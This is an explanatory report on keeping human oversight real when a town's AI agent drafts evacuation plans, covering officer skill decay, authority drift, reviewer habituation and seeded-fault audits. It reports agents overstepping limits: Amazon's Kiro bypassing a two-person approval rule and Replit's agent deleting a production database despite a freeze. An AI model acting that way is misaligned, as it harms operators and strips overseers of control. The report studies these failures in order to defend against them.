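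People with weaker skills plausibly miss more errors, but there is little direct evidence. The programmers who had used AI did worst on questions about errors, but this was on a quiz rather than in a review of an agent's work. Casner's pilots noticed nearly every instrument failure and had trouble only with working out what to do next. A wrong travel time may be harder to notice than a faulty altimeter, whose reading conflicts with those of the other instruments. Skill alone isn't enough, since Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI.

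The training loop is the most speculative part of the argument, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It could happen because developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer models that agree with them. A town can reduce the risk by forbidding its supplier to train the agent on approvals alone.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Their reply explains why adapting would be hard but doesn't show that it is impossible, and the Norwegian doctors, at least, showed no lasting loss.

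### What an approver can afford to forget

Some skills can safely lapse. Nobody in the town needs to be able to write out 180 bus runs by hand, and practising it would take time away from more useful training. Keeping up rarely used skills is expensive. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes this as having troubled system developers for decades, particularly in the military, where soldiers, like a town's evacuation planners, must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

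Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact syntax of code as AI tools spread, but think that those who supervise AI will still have to read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it. Pilots whom Volz interviewed preferred software for exact calculations, but made their own rough estimates to check that the results looked right.

A skill can lapse if the approver doesn't need it to judge a draft and the office has another way to do the task when the agent fails. The manager can forget how to write a full timetable, because a simpler plan is on file, but still needs to be able to estimate. After the breakdown that disabled 20 buses, for example, a manager who can multiply buses by seats and rounds would see in ten seconds that a four-round plan leaves 1,000 people behind, however well written it is.

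The manager also needs to know where the main figures come from, who would notice if they were wrong, and which roads and buildings usually cause trouble. These are the facts an agent is most likely to lack. Someone on every shift must also be able to run the plan on file and adapt it, for instance when a shelter fills up early.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it preserves or builds skill | Cost to the town |
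|---|---|---|
| Regular planning without the agent | Volz's students lost least when they always worked by hand, but still lost nearly a third of their score | A few hours per officer every three months |
| Notes or a sketch before seeing the draft | Wu and colleagues found larger gains in people who reasoned more for themselves | Minutes per plan |
| Simulated failures | Pilots who had practised failures did no better on new ones | Half a day, plus time to invent the failures |
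| Rotation between work with and without AI | Volz's alternating group ended up close to the group that worked by hand, but the Polish doctors alternated too and still found fewer adenomas | Low in a large office, high in one with four officers |
| Teaching newcomers without AI first | Programmers who handed their work to AI learned little | A slower start for each newcomer |

Planning regularly without the agent's help is the most direct remedy, but officers need the feedback that Volz's students didn't get. After an officer finishes a plan by hand, the agent can produce its own, and the dispatcher can go through the differences with the officer.

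Writing notes first takes so little time that it is worth doing even though the evidence for it is limited. Most experiments with this approach measured whether people made better decisions at the time, not whether they kept their skills. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the notes also leave a record for the office to review later.

Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three simulated failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar faults. Casner told Inside Science that pilots don't really learn how to investigate a problem. A town should therefore use a different failure in each drill, keep it secret beforehand, and judge officers on how they look for the cause.

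The pilots Volz interviewed thought it vital for newcomers to learn the calculations by hand first, because that is how people learn to estimate and to notice a wrong answer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds a reason to test newcomers without AI. It tracked 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those whose practice patterns suggested AI use improved more slowly, except among programmers on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers' explanation is that qualifying for those contests requires real skill, so the rosters include people who use AI alongside their own practice but not those who use it as a replacement. A test without the agent would similarly show a town whether a newcomer had learned to plan.

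### A practice schedule for the evacuation office

Nobody seems to have measured how often an emergency office should practise. Pilots provide a rough guide. Their mental skills had declined after four months without flying, and American rules don't let them fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity. Practising every three months is a reasonable start, and the office can adjust this once it has its own results.

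| When | Exercise | Time per officer per year |
|---|---|---|
| With every draft | Write down the expected number of rounds, the finishing time and the weakest road before opening it | A few minutes each time |
| Every month | Estimate how long an invented evacuation would take, then check the answer | 4 hours |
| Every three months | Plan the evacuation of one district by hand, then compare it with the agent's plan | 8 hours |
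| Twice a year | Handle an unfamiliar failure, such as bus positions that are 20 minutes out of date | 6 hours |
| Once a year, before the flood season | Run the plan on file without the agent, using a few real buses | 8 hours |

This adds up to about 26 hours a year, or roughly 1.5% of a full-time officer's working hours.

One of the quarterly exercises might give an officer 2,800 people, 25 buses and a 90-minute round trip. The buses carry 1,250 people per round, so the evacuation takes three rounds and 4.5 hours. A good answer would also mention that the third round carries only 300 people, so it needs 6 buses and leaves 19 free for breakdowns or another district. An officer who has worked this out by hand is more likely to ask why the agent's draft has no spare buses.

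Newcomers need more practice. In their first month, they could make three plans by hand with the dispatcher's help. In the second, they could ask the agent questions but not have it write a plan. In the third, the agent would write the drafts, and the newcomers would have to explain them and look for mistakes. They would then qualify for the rota by passing a test without the agent. A town that can't wait three months could pair the newcomer with an experienced deputy.

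If the budget shrinks, the office could hold one failure drill a year instead of two. It should keep the quarterly exercise, because it is the only one in which each officer builds a plan from start to finish. It should also keep the annual run without the agent, because the officers' power to refuse a draft depends on it.

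## Detecting authority drift and testing whether control is real

Officers who practise every three months may still be able to plan without the agent but no longer control the plans it writes. Suppose the manager lets the agent send detours straight to drivers during one bad storm, and nobody withdraws the permission afterwards. Over the next two years, officers read the drafts faster and choose from the options the agent offers. A planner leaves, and the town doesn't fill the post because a draft now takes five minutes. Through this authority drift, the agent has come to more or less run evacuations without anyone deciding that it should.

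Authority drift differs from "authorization drift", the term *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses for an agent that exceeds its permissions through a series of steps that each seem reasonable, such as reading more data than the task needs. Software can catch some authorization drift by comparing the agent's actions with its permissions. In authority drift, the agent may never break a rule, because people keep widening its permissions or stop using their own powers.

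### How control moves without a decision

The best-documented step is the accumulation of standing permissions, which let an agent do something repeatedly without asking. Claude Code users can write rules that allow shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

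Each of these users made a decision, so the figures don't measure only drift. But someone who adds a rule because they are tired of approving Python tests probably doesn't think of it as permission to delete files, even though a Python program can do that too. Rules also stay in a settings file until somebody removes them, so the share could rise even if people weren't becoming more permissive. Anthropic published the figures in support of auto mode, which ignores the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

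Old permissions cause accidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes 44 of 695 reported incidents as overextended authority, in which a permission outlasted the conditions that justified it. It also describes how Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in 2025, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Incident reports can't show how often old permissions cause accidents, because nobody reports the ones that did no harm.

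There is less evidence that machines increasingly frame people's choices. When Claude Code stops on its own, about 35% of the time it is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to work out who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. One average doesn't show a trend, but a town could take a similar measurement as a baseline and repeat it every year. The measure has another limitation, which is that a person who picks one of three approaches may count as the decision-maker even though the agent wrote the list.

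The last step, in which staff and deadlines come to depend on the machine's speed, is mostly conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that once most of a process is automatic, the steps that people still do become bottlenecks. They quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. This shows how much pressure human review can face, but these companies are automating on purpose. No study seems to have followed an ordinary office as it unintentionally adjusted to an agent.

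The town's mayor, used to getting a schedule in five minutes, might promise residents that the first bus will leave 15 minutes after the alarm. If an officer then took half an hour to review the draft, the mayor would have to break that promise.

### What happens to review over time

The best long-term evidence on review comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The changes were for public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in the first seven months of 2025. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

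| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In January, reviewers in these projects approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of people's. By June, they approved about 39% of agents' changes but only 29% of people's, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes hadn't become shorter, and approval rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date.

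Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, meaning that reviewers stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems approves more and comments less. The study didn't measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues accept that the agents may have improved.

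Review times don't settle the matter either. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue and then got less attention, but they can't separate waiting time from reading time in their data.

A follow-up with the same reviewers makes habituation look a little less likely. People wrote fewer comments, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found no significant decline in the comments' vocabulary, technical detail or practical suggestions. So a manager can't rely on well-written comments as a sign that nothing has changed.

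### The case that people rightly relax

People should spend less effort checking a system that has proved reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this view. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

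Interruptions are only a rough sign of oversight. About a third of them gave the agent missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also try harder tasks, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. People can test software before they release it, which Anthropic says makes it unusually easy to supervise, but a town can't test an evacuation plan on real residents first.

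More approvals and less effort fit both readings. To tell them apart, the town needs to know how many faulty plans get through, which depends on how many drafts are faulty and what share of those the officers catch. Suppose that when the town bought the agent, 10% of drafts had a serious fault and officers caught 80% of them, so 2 in every 100 drafts went ahead with a fault. Three years later, officers catch only 40%. If the agent has improved and only 2% of drafts are faulty, 1.2 in 100 get through, and the officers were right to relax. If 8% are still faulty, 4.8 in 100 get through, and the officers have relaxed too much.

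The town can estimate the share of faulty drafts by having someone closely check a random sample, including approved drafts that nobody complained about. To measure how many faults officers catch, it needs to give them drafts with known faults. It can also look at where officers have relaxed. If they are responding to the agent's record, they would check the order of streets less but still question trip times on a wet night, and they would read more carefully after the supplier replaces the underlying model. Habituation would probably reduce their attention to everything.

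Even when it is reasonable to relax oversight, someone should decide to do so. If officers no longer read the street order because it has been right for three years, the town can record that the agent now decides it. The town can review that arrangement later, which is much harder if the officers stopped reading without telling anyone.

### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What it appears to show | How it misleads |
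|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Whether officers say no | It falls when drafts improve and also when officers stop looking |
| Depth of edits | Whether officers work on the plan | Rewording 40 lines may change nothing, while correcting one trip time may change everything |
| Review time | Whether officers read the draft | The clock keeps running while the officer is on the phone |
| Comprehension test | Whether officers know what the plan will do | They may understand everything in the plan and still not notice what is missing |
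| Success of attempted stops | Whether people can halt the plan | It leaves out the times when nobody knew there was something to stop |
| Seeded faults caught | Whether officers notice errors | Officers may learn to recognise the kinds of fault that testers use |

Some of these measures are more useful when the town combines them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. The paper also compares review time with the time available for the decision, which would show the problem with the mayor's 15-minute promise.

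Officers' confidence in their own reviews is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. An officer who confirms that the totals add up may feel just as confident in a plan that wrongly assumes a road is dry.

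A record of attempted stops can show no failures even when control has failed completely. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's production database, although the founder had ordered a freeze on changes. As Wang and colleagues point out, the founder learned of this only after the agent had finished. The founder had no chance to attempt a stop, so a log of failed stops would have been empty. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. The town can also test this directly in a drill. Someone orders a stop without warning, and an observer counts the buses that still leave.

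Airports have long used seeded faults. Real weapons are rare in luggage, so many airports project X-ray images of weapons onto images of ordinary bags while security officers work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this and that airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too much. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Similarly, officers in the town might learn that a seeded draft always has one overfilled shelter, and get better at finding that fault but not others.

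### A worked audit

The following audit is invented. In the dry season, four duty officers each review 25 drafts, which takes just over four hours at ten minutes per draft. Of the 100 drafts, 30 contain a serious fault, such as a trip time from a dry road, and the other 70 are sound. The officers don't know how many are faulty, and they work on a copy of the software that can't dispatch buses.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
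|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Sound drafts | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All drafts | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The officers caught 30% of the faulty drafts, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Even at the top of that range, they would miss more than half of the faults. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the 30 results as independent when they come from only four people. An officer who caught 2 of 8 faults would have an interval of 7% to 59%, so the audit provides little information about individuals.

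The catch rate alone isn't enough, because an officer who rejected every draft would catch all 30 faults. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes or no in general. Researchers use it to study airport baggage screening, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In the theory, every draft causes the officer some suspicion, and the officer rejects the draft if that suspicion passes a threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the average suspicion that faulty drafts cause minus the average that sound drafts cause, measured in standard deviations.

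If *H* is the share of faulty drafts that officers reject and *F* is the share of sound drafts that they reject, then:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its average. The audit gives:

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76

A d′ of 0 would mean that officers rejected faulty and sound drafts equally often. With a d′ of 0.76, an officer who saw one faulty and one sound draft side by side would pick out the faulty one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The officers can tell faulty drafts from sound ones to some extent, since someone who rejected 16 drafts at random would catch nine or more of the faulty ones less than 2% of the time. But the estimate of d′ is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.4.

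The index also shows why telling officers to be stricter won't solve the town's problem. If their sensitivity stayed the same, officers strict enough to catch 80% of the faults would also reject about 53% of the sound drafts. The drafts need to make faults easier to see, for instance by giving the source of the trip time on the first page.

You couldn't have seen any of this from the rejection rate alone. The officers rejected 16% of the drafts, and they would have had the same seemingly sensible rate if they had rejected 16 drafts at random.

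In ordinary use, the rejection rate would be even less informative because faults are rarer. Suppose that 5% of real drafts are faulty and officers always reject 10% of the sound ones. If they catch 80% of the faults, they reject 13.5% of all drafts. If they catch only 30%, they reject 11%. An office that handles 50 drafts a year would reject about one fewer, which is too small a difference to notice.

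The audit probably overstates how well the officers catch faulty drafts. They knew it was a test, as Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers did, and they weren't taking calls about rising water. About one draft in three was faulty, which is likely to keep people more alert than one in twenty would. The town can't show an officer a false plan during a flood, but it could add a few deliberately faulty drafts to routine work during the year, as airports do with their stored images. The software would have to stop those drafts from being carried out even if an officer approved them.

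### When decisions should return to people

The town should set its thresholds before the audit. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can always justify its arrangements afterwards as the best possible. They also point out that a checklist is cheap but may not show whether oversight works. The town could tick "has a stop button" and "has trained its officers" and still catch 9 faults out of 30. No research says exactly where the thresholds should be, but these would be a reasonable start:

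| Finding | What the town does |
|---|---|
| Officers catch fewer than 21 of 30 serious faults | Improves the drafts' first page or the training, and repeats the audit within three months |
| Officers catch fewer than 15 of 30 | Has an officer set the trip time, the reserve and the order of districts before the agent drafts, and has a second person check the result |
| One stop order fails in a drill | Requires a person to release every bus until the software passes a new test |
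| Review takes longer than the timetable allows | Changes the timetable, or makes some of the decisions before the flood season |
| The agent has settled a question of values | Returns that question to the manager and adds the answer to the plan's commitments |
| A permission has no end date or nobody can explain it | Cancels it |

An office that catches 80% of faults would still score below the first threshold of 21 by chance in about one audit in 16, so a single low score should lead to a repeat audit rather than a change in who decides. Such an office would almost never score below 15.

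At 9 of 30, the town is well past the second threshold, but this doesn't mean that officers should go back to writing whole schedules by hand. If 5% of real drafts have a serious fault and officers catch 30% of those, 3.5 in every 100 drafts go ahead with one. Officers whose skills have faded may well make more errors than that in their own plans. The agent can keep working out the timetable while people take back the choices that shape it.

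The town can use the kinds of faults that officers missed to decide which choices to take back from the agent. Suppose the officers caught 6 of 10 overfilled shelters, 2 of 10 wrong trip times and 1 of 10 drafts that moved the nursing home to a later round. An ordinary program can check for overfilled shelters. An officer should phone the dispatcher about the trip time before the agent starts, and the manager should fix the nursing home's round in advance. If the officers pass a later audit, the town can give some of this work back to the agent, but it should record that as a decision.

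The manager shouldn't run the audit, because it tests the manager's own office. The supplier can provide the test copy of the software but shouldn't write the faults or see them beforehand, since it could adjust the agent or the screen to suit them. Planners from a neighbouring town would be well suited to write the faults, because they know how evacuations go wrong and have no stake in the result. The town's internal auditor could then run the exercise and report to the council, which has the power to withdraw the agent's permissions. Two towns could do this for each other at little cost.

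The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, covers decisions about individuals in its guidance *Human review*. It expects organisations to set acceptable error rates in advance, log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and report test results to senior management. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers deliberately supply misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose how much they have handed over to agents only voluntarily and by their own measures. They propose common measures, including how often reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws.

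The council should see the results for the whole office, while individual scores should go only to the officers, for training. If officers could lose their jobs over a missed fault, they would reject anything doubtful during the audit and return to their usual habits afterwards. Counting the sound drafts they reject would reveal some of this. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat such tests. For the town, an audit once a year before the flood season seems sensible, with an extra one whenever the supplier replaces the model or several officers leave.
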